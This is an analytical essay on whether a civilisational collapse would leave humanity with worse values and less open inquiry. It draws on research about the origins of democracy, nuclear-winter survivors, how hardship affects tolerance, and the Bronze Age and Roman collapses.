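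A review of Stasavage's 2020 book, reprinted in Diplomacy and Commerce, lists examples of government by consultation in ancient Mesopotamia, Buddhist India, the American Great Lakes, Mesoamerica and pre-colonial Africa, but the reviewer adds that autocracy came just as naturally. Small societies were not always consultative. In Democracy Paradox's *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), Stasavage cites the Kwakiutl of north-western America, who had relatively strong chiefs and less government by council.

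ASU News' *Deep history of democracy* (2026) describes a study of 31 ancient political units in Europe, North America and Asia. Some left no written records, so the researchers relied partly on architecture, such as the assembly hall in Athens and the several throne rooms in the central acropolis of the Maya city of Tikal. Gary Feinman, who led the study, and his colleagues found that the best predictor of autocracy was how rulers paid for their power, rather than the size of the society or the complexity of its bureaucracy.

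After a collapse, then, a good deal might depend on whether rulers needed their subjects' cooperation to raise revenue. A weak government that did not know how much its farmers had stored would have to bargain with them, while a warlord who controlled the last fuel depot could raise revenue without bargaining. Tomasik raises the possibility that a rebuilt world with less oil and metal might be more democratic, because some political scientists blame resource wealth for repression. He notes that others dispute this and think authoritarian governments simply extract their resources faster.

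To count the independent origins of democracy by a stricter standard, OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score each for how democratic it was and how far it descended from an earlier democracy, then quickly checked the borderline cases by hand. This left about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois, and Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico. OscarD concludes that if more than a few dozen independent societies survived a collapse, at least one would probably develop some democratic elements. The arithmetic supports this, since a 4-in-74 chance for each society, or about 5%, would give about an 86% chance of at least one democracy among three dozen.

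OscarD rightly calls this weak evidence. With only four cases, a slightly different threshold could double the count. The 74 civilisations were not all independent, so the rate among those that were could be much higher than 5%. A list of major civilisations also omits most of the smaller societies in which Ahmed and Stasavage found councils. In any case, one democracy among three dozen societies would matter little unless it influenced the others.

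Government by consent also differs from open inquiry. Democratic Athens executed Socrates in 399 BC for impiety and corrupting the young, while China's rival schools of philosophy flourished under kings. Even if councils reliably reappeared after a collapse, protection for dissenters might not.

### Luck and memory

People who think present values are partly a matter of luck expect regression to the mean, the tendency of a more ordinary result to follow an exceptional one. A simple model shows how the argument works. Suppose that the quality of a civilisation's values follows a bell curve across possible histories and that ours are *z* standard deviations above the average. Let *ρ* be the correlation between values before a collapse and values after recovery. If *ρ* = 0 the collapse is a complete reroll, and if *ρ* = 1 nothing changes. The expected loss is (1 − *ρ*)*z* standard deviations,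 and the probability that the rebuilt values are worse than ours is

Φ(*z*√((1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*)))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For a few illustrative cases, the probability that values get worse is:

| Standing of present values | Complete reroll (*ρ* = 0) | Partial memory (*ρ* = 0.5) | Strong memory (*ρ* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
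| Top 10% of histories | 90% | 77% | 62% |
| Top 1% of histories | 99% | 91% | 70% |

Nobody knows which row is right. OscarD offers one reason to consider the rows below the first, but is unsure whether it works. People in a world without democracies would probably never ask how common democracies are across reruns of history, so those who do ask probably live in an unusually democratic world.

The model also assumes that a rebuilt civilisation draws from the same curve as a first one. The average for rebuilt civilisations could be higher if survivors start out knowing that slavery is wrong, or lower if they start out with modern weapons and a recent war to avenge.

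### Who would survive

MacAskill's first reason for expecting worse values is that a catastrophe might literally destroy existing democracies. OscarD thinks this is wrong for nuclear war, and imagines a war that begins when a country losing a race to build superhuman AI panics and attacks. In this scenario, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, harvests fail in the resulting nuclear winter, and world population quickly falls below one billion.

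Such a winter would hit the north hardest. CU Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022) describes climate and crop models in which more than five billion people die of hunger after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Even after a relatively small nuclear war, starvation rates would be highest in northern countries, including Canada and much of Europe. Russia and China would also suffer terribly in a severe winter. Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, found that only five of 38 island nations could still feed their people after the most severe winter they considered: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. OscarD adds southern South America and possibly South Africa, and points out that these regions are unusually democratic.

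This is a good reply, but the democratic survivors would be few. The five islands have about 35 million people, roughly 4% of the survivors in OscarD's scenario. Some of these democracies are also insecure. V-Dem recorded the world's second-largest fall in democracy in 2025 in Vanuatu, after the United States, and lists Argentina among the countries becoming more autocratic. Boyd and Wilson warn that New Zealand relies on imported fuel and spare parts, and could fall back to something like eighteenth-century agriculture if trade ended. Its politics might then change as well.

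OscarD's reply also depends on a severe nuclear winter. *Extinction of the human species* reports that one modelling team expects far less soot and much milder effects. In that case most deaths would be in and around the targets, which would probably include the nuclear powers and their allies. NATO contains a large share of the world's liberal democracies, while most people in countries outside the fighting live under less democratic governments. MacAskill's worry would then look much more reasonable.

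A pandemic would probably favour democracies. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on regional resilience, reports that islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people during Covid-19, compared with 194 elsewhere, and that the more democratic islands controlled their borders more effectively. The countries that score best on health security are mostly rich democracies. A far deadlier disease might change the ranking, but remote islands would presumably keep their advantage.

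### Cooperators and looters

The kind of people who survive matters, as well as the country they live in. OscarD grants that ruthless people may do best in the first months, when they can seize food, but expects communities that cooperate well to outlast lone raiders over several years. OscarD therefore leans towards thinking that a collapse would select for cooperation, but offers no data for this.

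Jehn and colleagues provide some indirect support. They cite research on societies that lived through the sudden cooling of about 536 to 556 AD, which found better outcomes where more people took part in politics and where authority was shared. Trust in government and in other people also predicted better results early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Jehn and colleagues counted any factor that even one source linked to resilience, so their review shows what researchers believe more than it measures each factor's effect. They also note that societies tend to become more authoritarian during and after crises. Psychologists have separately studied whether hardship itself makes people less open.

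Cooperation within a group can also coexist with hostility to outsiders or to internal dissent. When someone suggested to Tomasik that survivors would have to become more peaceful before they could build an advanced civilisation, he replied that they might instead curb infighting through authoritarian rule or through loyalty only to their own group. Sparta, one of his examples of effective ruthlessness, was cohesive enough to defeat Athens. Selection for cooperators therefore gives little assurance of open inquiry, which requires people to tolerate unwelcome views from members of their own group.

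### How much people would remember

Unlike the first reformers, survivors would know that democracies had existed and that people had abolished slavery. OscarD expects this memory to remain moderately strong if recovery takes tens or hundreds of years, though perhaps not thousands. He expects people in places like Australia to want democracy back even if they lose it for a time, and suggests putting moral literature into libraries built to survive a catastrophe.

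The researcher David Manheim, replying to MichaelA, makes a parallel argument about technology. He thinks earlier societies were held back mainly by not knowing that progress was possible, and that survivors would know this unless nearly all knowledge disappeared. MichaelA finds this plausible for technology but is much less confident about political systems and moral views.

The difference exists because a working steam engine will convince anyone who sees it, but a description of democracy does not show that democracy works. Survivors might also blame democracy for the catastrophe. Educated Europeans knew about Athenian democracy for two thousand years and mostly took it as a warning. James Madison, who helped to design the American constitution, wrote that even if every Athenian citizen had been like Socrates, "every Athenian assembly would still have been a mob". The memory of Athens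 eventually helped people who wanted to revive democracy, but only after other things had made them want to.

Norms that people act on every day would probably last longer than ideas they admire in books. Few survivors of a war next year would think it acceptable to sell their neighbours into slavery, and they would teach their children the same. Their great-grandchildren, raised amid scarcity and raids, might come to accept it.

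### Whether free societies would outgrow the rest

Suppose a thousand communities survive and only fifty stay free. OscarD argues that the number of free communities matters less than which communities reindustrialise first and spread over the world. If free societies grow faster, they will come to dominate it.

The argument relies on *Why Nations Fail* (2012), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They distinguish inclusive institutions, which give many people a share in government, from extractive ones, through which a small group exploits everyone else. They argue that inclusive institutions encourage innovation and so sustain growth. Tomasik, who cites a review of the book, thinks that if the theory is right, more inclusive societies will tend to control humanity's long-run future.

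Under the same theory, however, extractive institutions can produce growth when an economy is far from the technological frontier, since it can copy what others have invented. After a collapse, every economy would be in that position. By Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the advantage of freedom would be smallest during the recovery, when the survivors were competing for control of the world. That advantage would grow once they reached the old frontier and had to invent again, but by then an extractive state might have conquered its rivals.

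Manheim similarly worries that central control might do well when the next steps in technology are clear, because markets are better at exploring while dictatorships may be better at exploiting what people already know. He is still fairly optimistic, because he knows of no clearly superior alternative to market economies and governments that respond to their people. MichaelA suspects that the world may have several stable arrangements. Democracies do well now partly because other rich countries trade with them, and they might do badly if most industrial states were Soviet in style and cooperated to hold them back. But MichaelA acknowledges that the first modern democracies emerged when nearly every other state was undemocratic.

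Open inquiry can survive without free societies winning everywhere, and a free society that recovered slowly might still catch up, unless the damage became permanent first. Denkenberger, commenting on OscarD's essay, warns that temporarily worse values could become permanent through global totalitarianism or by shaping the values of an advanced AI. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* defends the more general claim that events short of an existential catastrophe can have effects that persist on astronomical timescales. Whether the damage would last therefore depends largely on how easily values can lock in, which is also the main concern of those who fear stasis more than collapse.

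### Warning shots and extra time

Some people think a catastrophe might improve humanity's prospects by frightening it into taking bigger dangers seriously. Beckstead replies that such lessons are too specific. People cite the 1918 influenza pandemic when arguing for protection against disease, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. A commenter, Soeren Mindermann, objected that the pandemic did not result from a failure of global coordination, and that a catastrophe that did might teach people to coordinate better. Beckstead answered that coordination failures had contributed to many devastating wars without making the world much better at handling problems such as climate change.

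MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in a footnote to *How to make the future better*. He accepts that warning shots have some effect, but he thinks the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before Covid-19. In some ways it is worse off, because pandemics have become a partisan subject and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen.

The Second World War is probably the best counterexample. As Tomasik notes, governments founded the United Nations afterward to try to prevent another such war, and the great powers have not fought each other directly since. But he also says that the Second World War would not have happened without the First, and he thinks wars generally tend to cause more wars. Survivors of a collapse might also learn as much as the victors of 1945 did but lack the functioning governments needed to apply the lesson.

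Another reply is that if a catastrophe set back industry further than science and morality, civilisation would be more mature when it built its most dangerous technologies. Beckstead doubts that people can prepare decades ahead for something like advanced AI, because they don't yet know what they will need to do. He thinks the character of the people and institutions in charge matters more, and that a catastrophe would probably damage it. Mindermann pointed out that extra time might improve those people and institutions, perhaps through a few more centuries of social progress. Beckstead accepted that it might, but saw no reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than it slowed social progress.

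Beckstead has the stronger argument here, although the Black Death is some evidence against him, since institutions in Western Europe improved while the population was still depleted. A rebuilding society could copy much of its technology from books and machines, but it would have to re-create most of its institutions and habits of argument in person. If either recovered faster than the other, it would more likely be technology, and the survivors would then face the old dangers with less maturity than people have today.

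### What people forecast

Few people have put numbers on any of this. OscarD refers readers to a discussion that Aldred started on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. Aldred asked readers to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers fully, and to say in how many of them humanity would end up with worse, similar or better values in the long run. Four people gave figures:

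| Forecaster | Worse | Similar | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 30 | 1 |
| C | 45 | – | 55 |
| D | 33 | 33 | 33 |

The estimates for better values run from 1% to 55%. Forecaster C, who had led a discussion group on Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, left out the middle category because the range of possible outcomes was wide. Forecaster D would have said 50–50 without the middle category. A fifth person gave no figures but thought most modern values would survive if fewer than 99% of people died, although norms might collapse beyond repair.

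Similar forecasts can also come from different beliefs. In the bell-curve model, A's figures fit someone who ranks present values in the top 40% of possible histories and expects a complete reroll. The same figures fit equally well with ranking present values in the top 13% and expecting survivors to keep most of them (*ρ* = 0.9). B's figures imply that present values are in the top 8% even with a complete reroll, and higher if survivors keep any of them.

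C's group split over the same two issues. Its optimists assumed that present values are about average for histories like ours, and that survivors would start from a better moral position than people did in 1000 BC. Its pessimists thought humanity had been unusually lucky, perhaps in the top tenth of possible histories, and that any real collapse would wipe out education and literacy and return people to pre-industrial norms. D admitted having almost no idea, and added that very smart people had given almost exactly the same guess as A.

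## Whether hardship makes people less open

Those forecasts depend heavily on how survivors would behave. Social scientists have studied people after earthquakes, civil wars, banking crises and a pandemic. None of these events was a collapse, but the studies give some idea of which way attitudes move when life gets harder, how far, and for how long.

### Why hardship might close minds

From the 1970s, the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that openness grows out of existential security, the feeling that one can take survival for granted. People who grow up with that feeling come to value self-expression and free speech, while those who grow up without it put order and economic safety first. Inglehart also thought people form these priorities before adulthood and mostly keep them.

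To test this, he asked people to pick the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. In six West European countries in 1970, people over 65 who picked order and stable prices outnumbered those who picked participation and free speech by more than ten to one. Among people born after the Second World War, the two groups were about the same size. Surveys that followed the same generations for more than thirty years found little sign that people get more cautious with age, which could otherwise have explained the difference.

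The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a more biological account in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They think inclusive morality, which gives full moral standing to people outside one's own group, spreads only where threats are low, because human moral psychology adjusts to its surroundings. Some water fleas similarly grow defensive spines only where they detect predators. Signs of infectious disease, violence and competition for scarce resources trigger hostility to outsiders. Demagogues can fake these signs, as the Nazis did in occupied Poland with posters that linked Jews to lice and typhus.

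The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that a society's tolerance depends on whether living standards are rising. In his account, people judge their lives partly against their own past and partly against their neighbours. When incomes rise, most people feel they are getting ahead and mind less if other groups do too. When incomes stall, they can get ahead only at someone else's expense. Friedman therefore expects even a rich country to become less tolerant if it stops growing. In the United States, segregation laws spread across the South during the hard times of the late nineteenth century, and Congress passed the great civil rights laws during the long boom after 1945.

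All three theories imply that a period of troubles would make people less open, but they differ on the timing:

| Theory | What makes people less open | During a period of troubles | Once recovery starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inglehart | Growing up insecure | Slow decline, as new generations replace old ones | Slow return, after a generation has grown up secure |
| Buchanan and Powell | Signs of threat, real or faked | Fast decline | Return when the threats fade, unless rulers keep faking them |
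| Friedman | Living standards that stop rising | Decline as soon as growth stops | Return once incomes rise, even if people are still poor |

The last column matters a lot after a collapse because survivors might be poor for a century while their economy grows quickly for much of that time by copying old technology. Under Friedman's theory, they could become tolerant long before they were rich, but under Inglehart's they probably could not.

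### Strict norms in threatened countries

The broadest test of whether threats go with strictness comes from Gelfand and colleagues (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*. They surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003, asking how many social norms their country had, how clear these were and how strongly people disapproved of those who broke them. "Tight" nations have strong norms and little tolerance of deviance, and "loose" nations have the opposite. Gelfand and colleagues then compared tightness with each nation's history and institutions, after adjusting for income. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one, they found these correlations with tightness:

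| Feature of the nation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Population density in 1500 | 0.77 |
| Food deprivation | 0.52 |
| Natural disasters | 0.47 |
| Territorial threats from neighbours, 1918–2001 | 0.41 |
| Autocratic rule | 0.47 |
| Openness of the media | −0.53 |
| Share of people who sign petitions, demonstrate and so on | −0.40 |

This is roughly what Buchanan and Powell would predict, and the bottom three rows bear on open inquiry. But a correlation of 0.41 means that territorial threats account for only about a sixth of the differences in tightness. The direction of causation is also unclear, since an autocrat might both impose strict norms and provoke neighbouring countries. Gelfand and colleagues think the influences probably run both ways. They also acknowledge that their samples, of roughly 200 people per nation and about half of them students, were not representative.

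Some of the individual scores fit the theory badly. The three loosest nations were Ukraine, Estonia and Hungary, where communist rule had collapsed about a decade earlier. Ukraine had the lowest score, although it had also suffered famine, Nazi occupation and a severe depression within living memory. One explanation is that the fall of a regime leaves people unsure which rules still apply, so norms weaken first and tighten later, if at all. But Poland and the former East Germany scored much higher, so the pattern did not hold across all ex-communist countries. Norway, with one of the freest presses in the world, was tighter than China, so strict expectations about everyday behaviour can evidently coexist with freedom to criticise the government.

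The strongest correlation in the table is between crowding and strict norms. If crowding causes the strictness, a disaster that killed most people might loosen norms, even while hunger and raids tightened them.

Comparing countries at one time can't show what a new threat does, and the Covid-19 pandemic provided a better test. Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic across 43 countries*, compared surveys of 30,431 people from before the pandemic and from its first months. Handwashing norms became stronger, but overall tightness fell slightly, people punished rule-breakers slightly less often, and most other norms did not change consistently. This is evidence against a quick, general tightening under threat, though the threat was only a few months old and most governments were still working normally.

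### Religion after earthquakes and wars

Earthquakes are useful for studying the effects of hardship because nobody can predict them and no society causes its own. *Acts of God?* (Bentzen, 2018) combined earthquake locations with surveys of religious belief. Its main comparison covered 236 districts in 31 countries that were surveyed more than once. Where an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more struck nearby between two surveys, people's rating of the importance of God rose by 7.6 points on a 100-point scale, relative to districts without one. Churchgoing did not change. Future earthquakes had no effect on present belief, which suggests that belief was not already changing differently in the districts that were later hit.

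The effect faded within about 12 years and was close to zero in districts that earthquakes hit often. Bentzen thinks people turn to religion mainly to cope with surprises, and she found no effect from the risk of tropical storms, which forecasters can predict. If she is right, the early shocks of a long period of troubles would affect people more than the later ones.

Wars seem to have a similar effect. *War increases religiosity* (Henrich, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) is based on interviews with 1,709 people in 71 villages in Sierra Leone, Uganda and Tajikistan, conducted between five and thirteen years after fighting ended. People who had suffered more from the war were more likely to belong to a religious group, by 12 percentage points in Sierra Leone, 14 in Uganda and 41 in Tajikistan. The pattern held among Christians and Muslims, and within individual villages. At least part of the effect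 seems specific to religion, because war did not consistently make people more likely to join savings clubs, sports teams or neighbourhood associations. Henrich and colleagues start from the broader theory that outside threats make people follow all their group's norms more closely.

Religiosity is a poor measure of closed-mindedness. Quakers led the British campaign against the slave trade, and these studies don't show that newly devout people wanted to silence anyone. Disasters also sometimes provoke doubt. The Lisbon earthquake of 1755 struck on a church holiday, destroyed many churches and spared the red-light district. Bentzen notes that many thinkers connect it with the later decline of religion in Europe, but adds that people more commonly respond to disasters by turning towards God.

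### Votes after financial crises

Voting is more direct evidence on this question, because extreme parties often promise to restrict their opponents' freedom. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers more than 800 elections and over 100 financial crises in 20 advanced democracies from 1870 to 2014. In the five years after a crisis, the far-right share of the vote rose by about a third on average, for example from 6% to about 8%. The far left did not gain as much. Ten years after the crisis, the far right's extra support had disappeared. *Going to extremes* (2016), the journal version, puts the rise at 30%.

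Funke and colleagues found no similar pattern after ordinary recessions, or after severe slumps that did not involve a financial crisis. This is hard to explain if hardship alone drives the pattern, because a deep slump hurts people whatever its cause. They suggest that voters blame a banking crisis on greed, favouritism and bad policy, and then watch the government rescue the banks. If they are right, people's reaction depends on whether they think someone is to blame. Survivors would probably find people to blame more easily after a nuclear war than after a volcanic winter.

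Some of the other changes after financial crises are hard to describe as a loss of openness. Anti-government demonstrations almost tripled, and the number of parties in parliament rose and stayed higher. Gelfand's tight nations, by contrast, had fewer protests.

The ten-year recovery is also less comforting than it sounds, because an average over elections includes only countries that kept holding them. Germany held no free national election between the Nazi takeover in 1933 and 1949, so the worst political consequence of any financial crisis is largely missing from the later years of the average.

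Friedman treats the United States in the same depression as an exception. A quarter of its workers had no job by 1933, but voters elected Franklin Roosevelt, whose government widened economic opportunity and gave the old and unemployed new protection. Friedman acknowledges that his theory would have predicted the reverse, and suggests that the slump was so deep and widespread that Americans felt they were in trouble together. But federal and local authorities also pushed several hundred thousand people of Mexican descent, many of them American citizens, to leave the country. The Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm and domestic workers, and so most black workers in the South. The country's courts, newspapers and opposition parties nevertheless survived in good order.

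Germany's unemployment was at least as bad, and its democracy was fourteen years old. Comparing two countries proves little, but the contrast suggests that the state of a country's institutions at the start of a crisis matters at least as much as how severe the crisis is. A collapse would presumably damage the institutions too.

### War and cooperation

There is also evidence that hardship makes people more cooperative and generous. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the original data from 16 studies in places such as Sierra Leone, Uganda, Burundi and Nepal, comparing people who had suffered more violence with people in the same place who had suffered less. Those who had suffered more joined more groups, did more community work and behaved more generously in games played for real money. The overall effect was small, at 0.07–0.08 standard deviations,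 but it did not fade over the dozen or so years the studies covered.

In the games, exposure to war raised generosity towards members of a person's own group by about 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The effect on generosity towards outsiders was 0.04 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Young footballers in Sierra Leone who had seen more violence gave more to their team-mates but not to their opponents, and they received more yellow and red cards. In Tajikistan, where neighbours had fought each other, victims trusted people from their own village less, especially where the rival groups lived side by side.

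Later findings are less encouraging. FREE Policy Briefs (2025) reports that Uzbek victims of violence in Kyrgyzstan cooperated less even with other Uzbeks, and that caregivers in Uganda who had experienced violence contributed less to a common pot. Liu (2025), in *From Politicization to Vigilance*, found no long-run rise in political participation or helpfulness among victims of wartime violence. Kibris and Cesur, in *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?*, used a natural experiment among Turkish conscripts, which helps rule out that sociable people were more likely to end up in the fighting. They found little extra participation among men who had been in armed conflict, and more animosity towards minorities.

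The most complete review is by Barceló (2025), in *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence*. He obtained the data behind 172 studies in more than 50 countries and estimated the effects of violence on 22 outcomes. The ones that bear most on openness, in standard deviations, are:

| Outcome | Effect of exposure to violence |
|---|---|
| Voting for one's own group's parties | +0.12 |
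| Identification with one's own group | +0.08 |
| Sense of threat from the former enemy | +0.08 |
| Antagonism towards the former enemy | +0.07 |
| Membership of social groups | +0.07, but doubtful after correction for publication bias |
| Trust in people in general | No consistent effect |
| Support for authoritarian government | No consistent effect |
| Political or social intolerance | No consistent effect |

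The bottom two rows are the most direct evidence available on whether violence makes people less willing to tolerate dissent, and they are a problem for Buchanan and Powell. Victims became more hostile to the people who had attacked them, but not less tolerant of immigrants and other minorities. If signs of threat caused a general hostility to outsiders, tolerance of those groups should have fallen too. The Turkish result is probably compatible with this, since the conscripts were fighting Kurdish insurgents and some of the animosity may be aimed at Kurds.

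The evidence gives mixed support to MacAskill's prediction of a less cooperative, trusting and impartial culture. War does seem to make people more partial to their own side, but its effects on cooperation and general trust are unclear. This partiality could still harm open inquiry, because a group at odds with its neighbours may treat an internal critic as a traitor. Neither the games nor most of the surveys measured how people respond to internal critics.

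### From a decade to several generations

The median study in Barceló's review measured attitudes 11 years after the violence, and only about a quarter measured them more than 20 years after. Applying these results to a collapse that lasted for generations requires several assumptions, most of which look optimistic.

Bauer and colleagues warn that comparing people more and less exposed to a war cannot show how the war changes society as a whole. If a war made everyone in a country equally less tolerant, perhaps because the government used it to take over the newspapers, the measured difference between victims and non-victims would be zero. Barceló's null results therefore show that personal suffering does little to make people authoritarian, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of living in a country where everyone is afraid.

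Another assumption is that somebody outside remains secure. British troops and thousands of UN peacekeepers were in Sierra Leone when its civil war ended, and foreign donors helped pay for the recovery. The same applies to democracies that lose their freedoms for a time. Jehn's *Democratic Resilience* cites research by Nord and colleagues that found 52% of turns towards autocracy since 1900 were reversed, mostly within about five years, and 73% of those in the past 30 years. These figures are encouraging, but the countries usually had free neighbours, trading partners or allies who wanted them back. Jehn also cites the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who found that most transitions to democracy began with mistakes by autocrats, such as calling an election they wrongly expected to win. That fits Mill's view that suppressed opinions must wait for a lenient period, with no guarantee of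 how long the wait will be.

Generational replacement also matters. If Inglehart is right that people form their priorities by about 20 and keep them, and if adults live to about 70, then *t* years into the troubles, roughly *t*/50 of adults will have grown up during them. That share is 22% after 11 years, 50% after 25, and 100% after 50, so a study that measures attitudes after a decade would miss most of the eventual change. Bauer and colleagues found some support for the importance of youth, since war most strongly affected people who lived through it as children or adolescents.

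Russia is a partial test over a somewhat longer period. Inglehart and the sociologist Wayne Baker found that people in Russia and several other former Soviet countries moved back towards survival values during the 1990s, as their economies shrank, while people in most rich countries moved the other way. When Vladimir Putin's government began taking control of the main television channels after 2000, it met little effective resistance, perhaps partly because so many Russians had come to put order first. Poverty had not ended open inquiry in the 1990s, but it may have left fewer people willing to defend it.

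It is less clear how long such attitudes would outlast the hardship. Bentzen studied up to 17,000 Europeans whose parents had immigrated, and found that those whose parents came from earthquake-prone countries prayed more, although many had never felt an earthquake. She cannot entirely rule out that other differences between the countries explain this. Inglehart's surveys suggest that parents pass on their attitudes less strongly, since Europeans who grew up in the post-war boom had quite different priorities from their parents, who had lived through two world wars. Both findings could be true if families pass on religious practice more reliably than political priorities.

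A few years of hardship would probably have modest effects on how open people are, and many of those effects would fade. Fifty years would probably have much larger ones, though the evidence for this is thinner: correlations between nations, a theory about generations, and a few cases like Russia. Even then, the outcome would depend on who could exploit the change in attitudes. Bentzen cites a study of medieval Italian cities by Belloc and colleagues, who found that earthquakes delayed the move to self-government only where one person held both political and religious power. They argue that a shock that made people more devout also made them easier for such a ruler to control.

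## What past collapses destroyed and what survived

Studies of hardship rarely follow people for more than a few decades. Historians can follow whole societies through a collapse and for centuries afterwards, though with much thinner evidence. A great many people died in the collapses of Bronze Age Greece, the western Roman Empire and the Maya lowlands, but the damage to writing and learning varied widely. Two other cases count against the idea that collapse is what makes societies less open to inquiry. Science in the medieval Islamic world began to decline long before the Mongols sacked Baghdad, and the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population without bringing down its states.

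### Greece after the palaces

Between about 1220 and 1170 BC, most of the palaces in Greece burned or were abandoned, and the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey broke up. Devereaux (2026), in *Collections*, says the most likely cause was a combination of drought, costly wars, and refugees and raiders who spread disruption from each failing state to the next. In Greece, which suffered most, people stopped constructing large stone buildings for more than four centuries, and most towns shrank or vanished, although Athens did not.

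The settlement counts that Tainter gives would suggest a loss of almost 90% of the population. Murray (2017), in *Demographic and Domestic Economic Change in Early Greece*, thinks such counts exaggerate the loss, partly because scattered households with little pottery leave few traces. For the palace period she assumes about fifteen palace towns of 60 hectares each, 200 people to the hectare, and two and a half country people for every town-dweller, which comes to roughly 600,000. For the low point, around 1000 BC, she starts from the two million Greeks of the fourth century BC and works backwards, assuming growth of 0.3% a year:

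2,000,000 × e^(−0.003 × 600) ≈ 330,000

That is a fall of 45%. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. A rate of 0.25% would give 440,000 people in 1000 BC, a loss of about a quarter, while a rate of 0.45% would give only 130,000, a loss of more than three-quarters. Some archaeologists deny that there was any drastic depopulation. Murray replies that they have not explained why the remains from these centuries are so poor. On her middle estimate, Greece regained its old population in about 800 BC.

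Writing took about as long to return. Palace clerks had written Greek in a script called Linear B, mostly to list goods, land and workers, and the script disappeared with the palaces. *The Recovery of Literacy*, a chapter on the Greek Dark Ages, reports that the next known Greek inscriptions are graffiti on pots, none older than 750 BC. By then the Greeks had borrowed the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from the coast of what is now Lebanon. Nobody could read Linear B again until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952.

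Waal (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, doubts that there was a gap in Greek writing between the Mycenaean script and the alphabet. She argues that Mycenaean scribes did most of their writing on materials that have since rotted, such as leather, wood and palm leaves. The most common clay tablets are shaped like palm leaves, the rounded signs suit a pen better than wet clay, and the surviving records cover a year at most. Mycenaean kings also exchanged letters with the Hittite court. She thinks the Greeks adopted the alphabet well before 800 BC, also writing on perishable materials.

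Her case for lost Mycenaean documents is persuasive. Her case for continuous writing is weaker, because people painted signs on jars before 1200 BC and scratched letters on pots after 750 BC, and fired clay does not rot. If people had kept writing in the centuries between, some inscribed pots should have survived. People did write in Cyprus during this period, where a bronze skewer from about 1000 BC bears a Greek name in a script descended from the island's Bronze Age writing.

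Greece probably lost less than the phrase "forgot how to write" implies. *Aegean Bronze Age literacy and its consequences* attributes the narrow use of Linear B to Mycenaean society rather than to any defect in the script. Only a few clerks wrote it, all for the palaces, and it disappeared when the palaces fell. The alphabet later spread quickly among private people, who used it for poetry and obscene graffiti.

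Nobody knows whether ordinary people could criticise a Mycenaean king. The kings who came later had neither palace storehouses nor clerks, and Devereaux suggests that this near-clean slate helps explain why the Greeks developed the unusual institution of the self-governing city-state. In Homer's *Iliad*, which dates from around the time that writing returned, a common soldier called Thersites accuses King Agamemnon of greed in front of the army, and Odysseus beats him for it. Two centuries later the poet Xenophanes could mock Homer's gods openly. Clearing away the palaces may have helped open inquiry to emerge in Greece, but that took some six hundred years.

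Several of Greece's neighbours survived the Bronze Age collapse. Cline (2024), in *Resilience and Rebirth*, compares eight societies and finds almost complete collapse among the Mycenaeans and Hittites, while the Assyrians and Babylonians held on and the Cypriots and Phoenicians adapted and did well. Even so, Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended* mentions royal records of drought, famine and plague in Mesopotamia, where the old powers took centuries to regain their former standing.

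### The western Roman Empire

The western Roman Empire broke up during the fifth century, and in 476 the general Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy. Historians still argue about how much else ended.

The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins traces Rome's collapse through everyday objects in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005). In Roman Italy even farm buildings had tiled roofs, and peasants ate from well-made pottery from large, distant workshops. Both later became luxuries. In Britain, potters stopped using the wheel for nearly three hundred years. The Sutton Hoo ship burial of about 625, probably a king's, contained an imported wheel-made bottle that would have looked ordinary in a Roman kitchen. Cattle became smaller than they had been before the Romans came. The city of Rome had perhaps a million people at its height and a few tens of thousands by the later sixth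 century. It did not reach a million again until the 1930s.

Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) had instead described the period from about 150 to 750 in the Mediterranean world as one of religious and cultural invention, which produced the first monasteries, Augustine's theology and eventually Islam. Many later historians preferred to speak of "transformation" rather than decline.

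Some of this disagreement is about words. Middleton, in *That Old Devil Called Collapse*, observes that vagueness about what is collapsing, whether a state, a tradition or a whole civilisation, causes more dispute than the historical evidence does. Ward-Perkins and Brown can both be right, since a region can lose its tiled roofs while its theologians flourish. But Cline fairly objects that using only the gentler word for any collapse plays down how much people suffered. Ward-Perkins's evidence on living standards in the West, above all in Britain, is very hard to explain away.

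Brown's evidence is more relevant to the survival of ideas, but it is not very reassuring about open inquiry, because the religious authorities of the new age often punished dissent. Much of this punishment began while the empire still functioned. In 380 the emperor Theodosius made one version of Christianity the official faith. In the 380s a Roman court condemned the Spanish bishop Priscillian, usually counted as the first Christian the state executed for heresy. In 415 a Christian mob in Alexandria murdered the mathematician and philosopher Hypatia.

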